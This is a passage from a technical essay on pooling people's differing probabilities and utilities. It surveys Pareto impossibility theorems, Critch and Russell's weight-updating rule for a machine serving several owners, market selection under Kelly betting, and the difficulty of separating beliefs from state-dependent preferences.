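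The example is convincing, but it doesn't answer the argument about Ada and Ben. Ben had no interest in what Ada received, so no opposite interests canceled out. Nakamura shows that two weaker conditions lead to the same conclusion as the full Pareto condition. The planner must follow unanimous preferences between outcomes that are certain, and must respect each person's preferences about matters that affect only that person, such as the color of their shirt. So a planner who avoids the impossibility by giving up unanimity under uncertainty must be willing to overrule Ada about her own affairs, as well as to disregard the duelists' agreement.

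### Counting fewer agreements

Gilboa and colleagues apply the Pareto condition only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If all individuals are indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They prove that this holds exactly when the group's probabilities and utility are each linear combinations of the individuals', with the probability weights adding up to 1. They assume that every event with positive probability can be split into less likely ones.

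The proof starts with an event to which everyone gives a probability of 1/2. Everyone is so indifferent between getting prize *x* if the event happens and *y* if it doesn't, and getting *y* if it happens and *x* if it doesn't. The group must also be indifferent, so it must give the event a probability of 1/2. The rest of the proof extends this to events whose probabilities people disagree about.

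The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and some can be negative. With two colors of sun, any probability of green is some combination of 0.9 and 0.3. For example, 0.96 is 1.1 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.3. Keeping the pooled probability between Ada's and Ben's requires further conditions, which Mongin introduced.

Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, rule out negative weights by counting an agreement only if, roughly, everyone would keep their preference after adopting anyone else's beliefs. Hugo would refuse to fight if he had Ivan's beliefs, so the agreement to duel doesn't count. This condition also leads to averaging beliefs and utilities separately, and again doesn't determine the weights.

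Brandl does fix the weights. His rule gives equal weight to the beliefs of everyone who isn't indifferent between all options, and adds up their utilities after rescaling them to the same range. He derives it, for at least three people and four outcomes, from six axioms:

- when a person who was indifferent between everything forms a preference, it breaks the group's ties if the person's new beliefs and the group's old ones give the same probabilities for the outcomes;
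- preferences about redundant options, those that everyone considers exactly as good as some other option, don't affect how the group ranks the rest;
- if everyone is indifferent between all options, so is the group;
- no one can impose their beliefs on the group;
- small changes in individual preferences make only small changes in the group's;
- names don't matter.

The theorem leaves out cases in which everyone's utilities are identical or exactly opposed.

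Equal weights are reasonable when everyone should have an equal say, but they make an odd measure of power. Suppose Ada's budget is 90 and Ben's is 10. She would have about 96% of the green energy and 56% of the blue. With a pooled probability of 0.6, her expected share is about 80% and Ben's is about 20%, nearly twice his share of the spending.

A separate objection is that people can agree on a probability for bad reasons. Dietrich imagines citizens who all believe that Brexit would harm the British economy. Some believe that government advisers said so and were right, while others believe that the advisers denied it and were wrong. *Bayesian social aggregation* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) points out that following such agreements can contradict what everyone would prefer after sharing their private information. Suppose the sun could turn green, blue or red. Hugo has learned that it won't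 turn green, and Ivan has learned that it won't turn blue. Each considers his two remaining colors equally likely, so both give red a probability of 1/2, as does any weighted average of their beliefs. If they shared what they had learned, they would know that the sun will turn red. People who disagree because they have different information should therefore share it before anyone averages their beliefs, but this won't help those whose priors differ.

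### Averages and new evidence

Christiano accepted that his averaged beliefs might be incoherent and open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that someone with those beliefs would accept even though together they guarantee a loss. He replied that the user's AI could then run the Dutch book itself and do even better.

Dietrich shows how averaging leads to incoherence, using a version of the duel with three states:

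| | Hugo is stronger | Ivan is stronger | Ivan has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo's probabilities | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Ivan's probabilities | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Both men then learn that Ivan does not have a better weapon. If each man updates his own beliefs and the group averages the results, the group gives Hugo a 72% chance of being stronger. If the group instead updates its earlier average, the chance is 0.5/0.6, or 83%. In Dietrich's version, Ivan doesn't mind dying, and the group favors a duel only if Hugo's chance is above 80%, so it approves only if it averages before updating.

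A *geometric* average avoids this. It multiplies people's probabilities for each state, each raised to the power of that person's weight, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Dietrich considers rules for groups that face at least three states and whose members' utilities stay fixed. He proves that a rule meets the following conditions exactly when it combines utilities linearly and beliefs geometrically:

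- after everyone learns something, the group's new preferences are its old ones updated by Bayes' rule;
- when everyone has the same beliefs about everything, the group is indifferent wherever all its members are;
- the group's preferences change continuously with the members' preferences.

A geometric average also gives red a probability of 1 in the example with private information, because it gives zero probability to any color that someone with positive weight has ruled out.

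For Ada and Ben, the geometric average with equal weights gives green a probability of about 0.66. Ada's expected share is then 53.9% and Ben's is 46.1%, whereas they tie under the other kind of average, even though both averages treat them equally.

Updating a linear average on new evidence can also give the same result as averaging people's updated beliefs, if each person's weight changes in proportion to the probability they gave that evidence. Hugo gave a probability of 0.9 to what the men learned, and Ivan gave it 0.3. If their weights change from equal to 3/4 and 1/4, both methods give 83%. Dietrich notes that variable weights don't generally solve the problem, but he means weights that depend only on people's current preferences, while these depend on what people believed earlier. Critch and Russell's weights for a machine serving several people change in the same way. Christiano's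 average would therefore be coherent if influence changed in exactly these proportions.

### Criteria without a chosen average

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) avoid choosing weights for a pooled belief. They count an exchange as an improvement if everyone involved prefers it according to their own beliefs, and if there is some single belief under which they would all still prefer it, even if nobody holds that belief.

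In one of the paper's examples, Agnes gives her start-up a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry gives it only 30%, but the possible profit is large enough that he would invest in return for half of it. The deal passes the test because they would both want it if they both held Agnes's belief or both held Barry's. A bet on the price of oil between two people who make it because they expect different prices fails. The paper proves that no pure bet can pass, where a pure bet is an exchange that moves people away from holdings that were the same in every state.

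Ada's and Ben's purchases also fail the criterion. Suppose each started with 30 units of green energy and 20 of blue, and they traded until Ada had 45 green and 5 blue and Ben had 15 green and 35 blue. Each expects to gain, given their own beliefs. But Ada would want the trade only if the probability of green were above 0.77, and Ben only if it were below 0.45. The criterion doesn't rank their new holdings above their old ones, because the trade depends on their disagreement and no single belief supports it.

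*Belief-consistent Pareto dominance* makes the test stricter by requiring the shared belief to match the agents' beliefs about any event on which they all agree, because a belief that supports a trade is less persuasive if everyone involved already rejects that belief.

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, evaluate allocations under every weighted average of the agents' beliefs. They call an allocation *belief-neutral efficient* if it is efficient under all of these averages, and *belief-neutral inefficient* if it is inefficient under all of them. Their 2012 slides illustrate the idea with two economists who bet $100 on whether a pillow has a natural or an artificial filling. Each is 90% sure of being right. To settle the bet, they must cut the pillow open and split the $50 cost of replacing it. Each expects to gain $80 from the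 bet and pay $25 for the pillow, for a net gain of $55. Under any shared belief, they lose $50 between them.

An evaluator who measured power this way would report a range. Ada's and Ben's expected shares are each between 31.25% and 68.75%, depending on which average is used. Neither is ahead under every average, which agrees with the unanimity order.

*Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) studies how a planner should choose among people's beliefs if the planner worries that all of them may be distorted. This approach gives a reason to prefer some beliefs to others, but the reason depends on what the planner considers a distortion.

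### How much agreement is enough?

The impossibility for Ada and Ben relied on each having exactly one prior. If people have sets of priors, as in Bewley's theory, a planner can respect everyone despite some disagreement. Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that a planner who follows all unanimous preferences can give everyone positive weight only if at least one prior is in everyone's set. If Ada takes seriously every probability of green from 0.5 to 0.9, and Ben every one from 0.3 to 0.6, the planner can respect both by using only probabilities from 0.5 to 0.6.

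Nakamura proves that this solution disappears when people find some priors more plausible than others. In his model, person *i* has a utility function $u_i$ and a function $c_i(p)$ that measures how implausible they find each probability distribution *p*, with 0 for the most plausible. They rank option *f* at least as high as option *g* when

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u_i(f(s))+c_i(p)\;\ge\;\sum_s p(s)\,u_i(g(s))\quad\text{for every } p.$$

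The planner, whom we number 0, has preferences of the same form. Assume that utilities are unbounded and that for each person there are two outcomes between which only that person has a preference. If the planner ranks *f* at least as high as *g* whenever everyone does, there must be nonnegative weights $\alpha_i$ and a constant β such that

$$u_0=\sum_i\alpha_i u_i+\beta\quad\text{and}\quad c_0(p)\ge\alpha_i c_i(p)\ \text{ for every } i \text{ and } p.$$

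Any distribution the planner finds most plausible has $c_0(p)=0$, so it must also be most plausible to everyone with positive weight. If no distribution is most plausible to everyone, the planner has to give somebody zero weight. For example, if Ada found 0.61 most plausible and Ben found 0.60 most plausible, the planner could not give both positive weight, however similar their other opinions were.

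Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, return to sets of priors but add people's doubts to what the planner must respect. Their condition is that if nobody judges *f* at least as good as *g*, the planner doesn't either. They again assume that each person cares about some pair of outcomes that leaves everyone else indifferent. They prove that the condition holds exactly when the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant, with nonnegative weights that are not all zero, and one of the following is true:

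- everyone with positive weight has the same single prior, and the planner's set includes it;
- only one person has positive weight, and the planner's set includes all of that person's priors.

The planner may have to ignore people even when they all have the same set of priors. In the paper's example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, consider a reform. In one state it gives Ann a utility of 30 and Bob −70, and in the other state the reverse. Keeping the current policy gives both 0. Both consider every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible for each state. Ann can't conclude that the current policy is at least as good as the reform, because she expects 10 from the reform if her good state has a probability of 0.8. Bob can't either, because the same is true of his good state. Under the condition, the planner therefore can't conclude it, even though the reform gives an average utility of −20 in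 both states. The politicians' shared doubt is another case of spurious unanimity.

Kurata and Nakamura then apply the condition only to options on which people's tastes agree. If we pick one prior from each person's set, in any combination, the planner's set must now include some average of the priors we picked. A single pooled belief can sometimes meet this requirement. If Ann's probabilities for a state run from 0.6 to 0.8 and Bob's from 0.2 to 0.3, any figure from 0.3 to 0.6 works. But if both ranges run from 0.2 to 0.8, no single figure is enough, because we could pick 0.2 from both or 0.8 from both, so the planner's set must include both figures.

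Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, prove a similar theorem for people who agree on all probabilities but are unsure of their own tastes. Their theorem is about unknown goals rather than disagreement about the future.

### Measuring one member's power

Most of these theorems concern a planner who has to balance people's conflicting interests. Measuring Ada's power involves no such conflict. As judges, Ada and Ben may disagree about how much energy a holding will provide, but both count more energy as more power. Spurious unanimity therefore can't arise, and the impossibility theorems don't rule out a pooled belief. The pooled 0.6 lies between their priors, so it also respects the unanimity order.

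The results about shared tastes and new evidence still apply. If every judge considers the same range of probabilities plausible, a single pooled figure is more precise than any judge's opinion. If evaluators update a measure as evidence arrives, averaging beliefs before or after updating should give the same result.

A pooled score can also be a poor guide to action. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler think that averaged preferences suit choices a country must make as a whole, such as whether to use nuclear power or go to war, but are not very relevant to decisions people make separately. Suppose an assistant could exchange Ada's holding of (45, 5) for (25, 40). The exchange raises her expected energy from 29 units to 31 under the pooled probability of 0.6, but lowers it from 41 to 26.5 under her own prior.

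## How does power shift when the future shows who was right?

The weights in a pooled belief need revisiting when evidence arrives, because some people will have given what happened a higher probability than others did. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) worked out how a machine that serves two people with different priors should change the weight it gives each of them.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects

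0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27.

Both prefer the second plan, which is in effect a bet on the color.

A robot that gave fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's utilities could not carry out this plan. The color doesn't change what the cake is worth to either of them, so the robot would face the same choice whether it saw red or green. With a weight on Alice between 1/3 and 2/3, it would always split the cake. With a lower weight it would give Bob everything, and with a higher one it would give Alice everything. At exactly 1/3, splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob score the same, so the robot could use the color to break the tie, but Alice would never get more than half and would expect at most 20. The same is true of Bob at 2/3. Every fixed weight therefore leaves at least one of them worse off than the bet does.

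### The rule for changing weights

Critch and Russell's main theorem describes every policy that is Pareto optimal when each person judges it by their own beliefs. Let $w_i$ be the weight on person *i* at the start and $p_i(o)$ the probability that person *i* gave to the observations *o* the machine has made so far. The machine must choose the action *a* that maximizes

$$\sum_i w_i\,p_i(o)\,\mathbb{E}_i\left[U_i\mid o,a\right],$$

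where the last term is the utility that person *i* would expect after those observations and that action. So the machine multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what it saw.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out red, their rescaled weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3. If each had been only 60% sure of their color, the weights would have become 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would have split the cake. That also suits Alice and Bob, since a bet would have given each an expected 18, less than the 20 each gets from splitting.

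The proof turns a problem with two people into a problem with one. The machine can choose between policies at random, so the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex set. Any Pareto optimal policy therefore maximizes some weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities.

Suppose one person faces a hidden coin toss. With probability $w_1$, the coin lands on Alice's side, which means the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts. Otherwise, the same holds for Bob. This person's expected utility is exactly the weighted sum, so the best policy for them is also best for the machine. When new evidence arrives, they use Bayes' rule to update the probability that the coin landed on Alice's side, which multiplies it by the probability Alice gave to the evidence. The changing weights are these updated probabilities.

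Nobody has to believe the coin is real. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the paper, Critch (2017) calls it a fiction that ties facts about the world to facts about whose goals are correct. He also speculates that a person who combined several outlooks in this way might feel, as evidence came in, that they were finding the answer to a moral question.

If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, they give the same probability to every observation, so multiplying both weights by that probability doesn't change their ratio. The fixed weights of Harsanyi's theorem are therefore a special case.

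### What the bargain leaves open

Critch and Russell assume that Alice's and Bob's priors are common knowledge when they set up the machine. Otherwise, the bet might rest on a misunderstanding. If Alice knew that Bob had glimpsed the cake through a window, she should revise her own opinion before agreeing. The assumption means that they have already heard each other out and still disagree. In the earlier paper, Critch suggests that people who haven't reached this point could trade information for influence, with Alice accepting a lower weight in return for what Bob knows.

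People may also have a reason to lie about their priors. A machine might divide the sun's energy between Ada and Ben, starting with equal weights. With logarithmic utility, it would give each person a share equal to their current weight. If Ada honestly reports a 0.9 probability of a green sun, she gets 75% of the energy under a green sun and 12.5% under a blue one. If she reports 0.77 instead, she gets 72% and almost 25%. She prefers the second pair because she gives up little of her large share under a green sun and nearly doubles her small share under a blue one. Critch lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems.

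The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights either. A policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob is Pareto optimal, but Bob would never agree to it if he could do better with a machine of his own. So the starting weights must come from bargaining, which depends on how much power each side already has. Critch and Russell hoped that nations able to strike such bargains would share a powerful AI system rather than race to build rival ones. They added the condition that the parties must still be willing to honor the contract after its bets are settled. A nation that loses most of its influence through those bets has a motive to break the contract.

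One can also doubt that the cake bet is an improvement, because it produces 30 units of utility in total whatever the color, while an even split produces 40. Alice would accept the bet only if she believed the probability of red was above 2/3, and Bob only if he believed it was below 1/3. No single belief would lead both to accept, so the bet fails the test of Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, which requires such a belief. But Alice and Bob own the machine, and both would choose one that bets over one that doesn't.

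### Shares of power as probabilities

Ada and Ben's panels shift power between them in the same way, even though the two of them never built a machine. Each spent half the money, so their starting weights are equal. Ada gave green a probability of 0.9 and Ben gave it 0.3.

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spending | 50% | 50% |
| Weight × probability of green | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Share of energy if green | 75% | 25% |
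| Weight × probability of blue | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Share of energy if blue | 12.5% | 87.5% |

The formula for an agent's share, $w_i\,p_i(s)/\sum_j w_j\,p_j(s)$, is Bayes' rule. An outsider who thought Ada and Ben equally likely to have the right prior would give Ada's prior a probability of 75% after seeing a green sun. The power vector lists in advance the probabilities the outsider would give to each agent's prior after seeing each color.

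Under this reading, wealth works like a reputation for being right. If Ada had started with 90% of the wealth, a blue sun would have cut her share only to 56%, even though Ben had given blue seven times the probability she had. An agent that starts with more wealth can be wrong more often before it loses its lead.

The match with Bayes' rule depends on logarithmic utility. In the cake example, a red cake gives Alice 90% of the weight but all of the cake. The rule for weights is more general. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) derive it for a whole economy, where in every Pareto optimal allocation, each trader's weight is multiplied by the probability that the trader gave to the history so far. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality*, Toda (2026) credits Rubinstein (1976) with the earlier result for logarithmic utility, that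 investors divide their money in proportion to their beliefs and prices then reflect a wealth-weighted average belief.

### Betting again and again

A single change of color is weak evidence of whose prior was better. Ben gave a green sun a 30% chance, so seeing one hardly refutes him. Repeated events are more informative.

Suppose the sun's color is drawn independently each year, and the true probability of green is 0.6. Ada, Ben and Cara start with equal wealth, and Cara believes the true probability. Every year they reinvest all their wealth in proportion to their beliefs, which never change. Each person's share of wealth is then multiplied by the ratio of the probability they gave that year's color to the wealth-weighted average of everyone's probabilities for it. The table shows what happens if green comes up in exactly six years out of ten.

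| Years | Green years | Ada's share | Ben's share | Cara's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 3 | 13% | 24% | 63% |
| 10 | 6 | 4% | 12% | 84% |
| 30 | 18 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 99.7% |

Ada does worse than Ben, although 0.9 and 0.3 are equally far from 0.6. What matters is a different distance, called *relative entropy*. If *q* gives the true probabilities and α the fractions of wealth that someone invests in each state, it is

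$$I_q(\alpha)=\sum_s q(s)\,\ln\frac{q(s)}{\alpha(s)}.$$

Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, show that when two people keep their investment fractions fixed, the logarithm of the ratio between their wealth changes each year, on average, by the difference between their relative entropies, which measure how far their fractions are from the true probabilities. Ada's relative entropy is 0.31 and Ben's is 0.19, so her wealth typically shrinks by about 11% a year compared with his. She falls behind because she puts only a tenth of her money on blue, which comes up four years in ten. She would beat Ben in the long run only if the true probability of green were above about 0.64. Someone who puts nothing on blue loses everything in the first blue year and can never recover.

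Ada, Ben and Cara follow the Kelly betting rule. Its main attraction, as Beygelzimer and colleagues describe it, is that over enough rounds a Kelly bettor almost certainly becomes richer than an otherwise identical person who bets differently. Suppose both colors cost the same and two people know that green has a probability of 0.6. The first puts everything on green each year and expects a return of 20%. The second, the Kelly bettor, puts 60% on green and 40% on blue, and her wealth typically grows by only 2% a year. If green comes up in all ten of the first ten years, which has a 0.6% chance, the first person ends up with more than a thousand times the original stake. Otherwise, that person has nothing.

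This example also bears on a dispute over whether reckless investors can survive as a group. Blume and Easley discuss a 1991 paper by DeLong and colleagues, who argued that although each overconfident trader is likely to do badly, a few do so well that the group's share of wealth rises. If a thousand people each bet everything on separate events of this kind, about six would still be winning after ten rounds, and those six would own a fortune. But after 20 rounds, the chance that even one had any money left would be less than 4%. DeLong and colleagues' traders were less extreme, but Blume and Easley show that the 1991 argument has the same flaw, because it lets the number of traders grow without limit before letting time pass. With any fixed number of traders, the group's share eventually goes to zero.

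### Prices that follow the evidence

In a prediction market where everyone bets by the Kelly rule, the price of a contract on an event equals the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by wealth. Bettors who gave more probability to what happened gain wealth from the others, which moves the price toward their beliefs. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 bettors with equal starting wealth and random beliefs that never changed. When the event had happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, the richest bettors were those whose probability was close to 2/3. The distribution of wealth closely matched the updated beliefs of a single Bayesian who had started out thinking all probabilities equally likely. Blume and Easley describe the same finding as "the market is a Bayesian learner".

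The market's forecasts are also nearly as good as its best member's, even if an adversary chooses the events. A forecaster's score is the sum of −ln *p* over all events, where *p* is the probability they gave to what happened, so lower is better. If someone starts with a share $w_i$ of the wealth and has score $L_i$, and the market price has score *L*, they end with a share of $w_i e^{L-L_i}$. Nobody can own more than 100%, so *L* can exceed $L_i$ by at most ln(1/$w_i$). For someone who starts with 1% of the wealth, this is about 4.6, however many events there are.

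A bettor who doubts their own opinion can stake only a fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as making a full Kelly bet with a belief between one's own and the market's. If Ada staked half the recommended amount, and she and Ben had equal wealth, the price of green would be 0.5 instead of 0.6, and she would bet as if her probability were 0.7. Her share would then rise to 70% after green, instead of 75%, and fall to 30% after blue, instead of 12.5%. But her opinion would count for only half as much as Ben's in the price.

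Weighting by money matters in disputes about election markets, whose traders may not resemble the voters. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that the price depends on how much money each kind of trader commits, not on how many there are. Even if an unrepresentative group commits a lot of money, it distorts the price only if its members also misjudge the electorate.

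### When the most accurate agent wins

Economists had long argued that traders with accurate beliefs do better in markets. In 1964 Paul Cootner reasoned that traders who forecast better than average would accumulate wealth, which would give their forecasts more weight in the price. Blume and Easley named this idea the *market selection hypothesis* and helped establish when it holds.

Sandroni proved in 2000 that if all traders in a standard model of asset markets are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only those with correct beliefs survive, meaning that their consumption doesn't shrink toward zero. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to every Pareto optimal allocation in an economy of bounded size, which includes every equilibrium with complete markets, where people can trade claims on each state. Survival in the long run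 then depends only on beliefs and patience, although attitudes to risk determine how much changes hands after any one event.

In the simplest case, where each period is independent of the others, the survivors must have the highest value of

$$\ln\beta_i-I_q(p_i),$$

where $\beta_i$ is the trader's *discount factor*, the value they place on utility one period later compared with the same utility now. A patient trader with wrong beliefs can therefore outlast an impatient one with correct beliefs. People with logarithmic utility save a fraction of their wealth equal to their discount factor. If Cara saved 80% of hers each year, Ben would eventually overtake her if he saved more than about 97%, even with green at a true probability of 0.6.

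Traders with accurate beliefs can also lose ground because the right bet isn't available. Blume and Easley give an example in which two people can save only through one asset. One correctly expects it to double their money, and the other wrongly expects it to triple. The optimist therefore saves more, and the optimist's wealth grows faster. The accurate trader's share of the pair's wealth starts at 50%, falls to 40% after one period and is below 2% after ten. The optimist's error would be costly if the accurate trader could buy a claim that paid only when the return was lower than the optimist expected, but the single asset doesn't allow that bet. In economies that grow or shrink without limit, people's utility functions can also affect survival.

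Sometimes no one wins for good. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, study traders who are equally fit by this measure. If green had a true probability of about 0.64 and only Ada and Ben were trading, each would forever alternate between owning nearly everything and owning almost nothing. The price of green would keep swinging between values near 0.9 and 0.3 and would not settle at the true probability, because neither trader's belief is correct.

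### Learning and dying

Ada, Ben and Cara never change their minds, but real investors learn. Easley and colleagues compare several ways of learning when each state has a fixed true probability. A Bayesian who considers finitely many possibilities survives if the true one is among them, even against a rival who knew it from the start. But if green has a true probability of 0.6 and the Bayesian considers only 0.9 and 0.3, they will become almost certain of 0.3 and lose their wealth to any rival whose beliefs gradually approach the truth. Even tiny random mistakes in updating can have the same result.

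The alternative is a *no-regret* method, which needs no list. An investor's regret is the logarithm of the wealth that the best fixed division, chosen with hindsight, would have earned, minus the logarithm of the wealth they have. Easley and colleagues show that an investor survives only if their regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a constant. Regret that grows with the logarithm of time is excellent by the usual standards of machine learning, but it is too high to survive against a Bayesian whose list includes the truth. The loss can be slow. With two states, a Bayesian who starts by considering every possible probability has a regret of about half the logarithm of the number of rounds, so their wealth relative to the better-informed rival halves each time the number of rounds quadruples.

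People may not live long enough for such differences to matter. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), Bouchaud and Farmer study a market in which newcomers with random beliefs replace those who die. Market selection fails because accurate people die before they can benefit from their better beliefs. Unusually, the probability of each event in the model equals the average of everybody's beliefs about it, so there is no truth outside people's opinions for anyone to discover.

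Disagreement in this model never ends, and wealth becomes very unequal. Bouchaud and Farmer reported a Gini coefficient of 0.7, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same wealth and values near 1 mean a few people have almost all of it. Toda found that they had averaged the wealth of each line of successive people over 250 dates before comparing the lines, which evens out the swings. At a single date, the coefficient was 0.883, and the median person had about 0.5% of the average wealth, compared with 39% in the original paper. Toda's figures are the relevant ones for measuring power, because people use the power they have on a given day rather than an average over generations.

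### Were the losers ever powerful?

Before the sun changes color, Ben has half the wealth. But if the true probability of green is 0.9, as Ada believes, anyone who knew this would expect him to lose most of it. There are good arguments for and against saying that he has half the power.

One argument in favor is that Ben's money buys as much as Ada's today, so he could hire as many guards or fund as large a campaign. In a prediction market, his belief would count as much as hers and pull the price of green down to 0.6. Bouchaud and Farmer's rich agents likewise determine market prices, even though they would lose everything if everyone lived forever. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) adds that successful bold bets can make such people extremely rich for a time. Ben could also change his mind and buy green panels while they are still for sale. On this view, having power doesn't depend on using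 it well, so Ben's false belief is a mistake in how he uses his power.

The argument against starts by defining power as the ability to bring about what one wants. At the true probability of 0.9, Ada is right to expect 68.75% of the energy, which leaves Ben an expected 31.25%, well below his half of the spending. If they bet every year and neither changed their mind, Ben would typically have only about 2% of their combined wealth after five years, so his wealth today greatly overstates what he can do in a five-year project.

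Which answer is better depends on whether Ben can still change his plans. If he can, his wealth measures what he could do with better advice, and someone bargaining with him today should take it seriously. If he is already committed to his panels, or too stubborn to reconsider, the lower figure is a better guide to what he will control. But an evaluator needs the true probability to calculate that figure, and the outcome of a one-time event won't reveal it.

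Wealth can also understate a person's influence. *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (2026) describes an investor whose share of consumption shrinks to zero because she disagrees so much with the other investor. Her beliefs can still affect the prices of bonds that pay out in the distant future. Her share of consumption depends on total disagreement, but her effect on those prices depends on net disagreement, since periods when she is too optimistic can offset periods when she is too pessimistic.

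## Do the weights on future states express beliefs or preferences?

The argument that Ben has less power than his wealth suggests assumed that he is wrong about the sun. But he may have bought mostly blue panels because energy would matter more to him under a blue sun, not because he expects one. Taylor treated the two motives as equivalent.

Suppose a new buyer, Nora, also has 50 to spend. She considers the two colors equally likely but values each doubling of her energy nine times as much under a green sun as under a blue one. She therefore maximizes 0.5 × 9 ln *g* + 0.5 × 1 ln *b* and buys the same panels as Ada.

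| | Ada | Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of green and blue | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Value of doubling her energy under each | 1 and 1 | 9 and 1 |
| Probability × value | 0.9 and 0.1 | 4.5 and 0.5 |
| Panels bought | 45 and 5 | 45 and 5 |

Purchases, like any choice among holdings, depend only on the ratio between the two products, which is 9 to 1 for both women. Suppose we multiply a person's probability for each state by a positive number, which can differ between states, and divide the utility of everything in that state by the same number. The person's choices stay the same, even after we rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Utility is *state-dependent* when the value of a prize depends on which state occurs. It is then hard to recover someone's probabilities from their choices, and economists call this an *identification problem*.

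Watching how people respond to evidence doesn't always show whether their weights express beliefs or preferences. Suppose a telescope gives a reading that both women consider twice as likely if the sun will turn blue. Ada's probability for green falls to 9/11 and Nora's falls to 1/3. But Nora still cares nine times as much about green, so multiplying her probabilities by how much she cares gives a green-to-blue ratio of 9 to 2, the same as Ada's. If they can still exchange panels at the original prices, both will move to about 41 green and 9 blue.

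### What bets can reveal

The statistician Leonard Savage built the standard theory for inferring beliefs from choices. Roughly, if someone would rather win a prize when the sun turns green than when it turns blue, they must think green is more likely. The inference works only if the prize is worth the same to them in both cases.

The game theorist Robert Aumann challenged this in correspondence with Savage, which Jacques Drèze later made public. His *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* appeared in a 1987 collection. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) develops the letter's famous example. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Because he is a surgeon, she wants to know what he thinks of her chances, and she asks a decision theorist to find out by offering him bets. He thinks she is as likely to be cured as to die, but losing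 her would change what money is worth to him.

If he would enjoy everything half as much without her, a theorist would infer from his bets that he gives her a 2/3 chance of living. If he would not care about money at all without her, the theorist would infer that he is certain she will live. In both cases his choices meet all of Savage's conditions, so the theorist cannot detect the error from them.

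Some kinds of state dependence do show up in a person's bets. Suppose Mr. Smith would become more cautious as a widower, so that an amount *x* would be worth *x* to him if his wife lived and √*x* if she died. Suppose he also gives a 10% chance to her living and going home within a week. For a prize of 100, a bet on the quick recovery is worth 10 to him and a bet on her death is worth 5, so he prefers the first. For a prize of 9, the values are 0.9 and 1.5, so he prefers the second. The event he would rather bet on depends on the size of the prize, which violates one of Savage's conditions.

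Savage replied that such examples misdescribe the prize, which is "$50 and the operation has failed" rather than just $50. That prize can have the same value in whichever state it occurs. Baccelli objects that Savage's theory requires people to rank every way of assigning prizes to states, including those that give "$50 and the operation has succeeded" in a state where the operation failed. Redescribing the prizes also rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although economists routinely use state-dependent utility to study insurance.

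The probabilities we infer from someone's choices depend on which prize we assume has constant value, even when nobody's tastes change. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed this with two currencies in 1990. For example, suppose a euro will be worth either one dollar or two, and someone is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first case and winning a dollar in the second. If they value dollars equally in both cases, they must consider the cases equally likely. If they value euros equally in both cases, a dollar is worth half as much to them in the second case, so they must consider that case twice as likely as the first. We can't tell from their choices which currency to treat as constant.

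Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, finds the same problem in bets on hyperinflation, since ten dollars buys little after hyperinflation. He suggests imagining a prize that events on Earth can't affect, such as a happy planet appearing far away. If someone is indifferent between getting the planet if there is hyperinflation and getting it with a known chance of 10%, they give hyperinflation a probability of 10%. But he finds that this prize also fails for some questions. A bet on whether we live in a simulation has to specify whether the planet would appear inside or outside it, and an extra planet may be worth less in a universe already full of alien life.

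### Evidence beyond ordinary choices

We could ask Ada and Nora what they would buy if a fair coin decided the sun's color. Ada would buy 25 panels of each kind, while Nora would still buy 45 green and 5 blue. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) uses this kind of evidence. It requires a person's actual preferences to be consistent with those the person would have under a hypothetical probability distribution.

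This may still not settle the matter. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* points out that the method relies on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical distribution and doesn't guarantee a unique answer. For example, if a person with Ada's beliefs and tastes failed to set her own opinion aside, she would answer 45 and 5, and we would mistake her for Nora.

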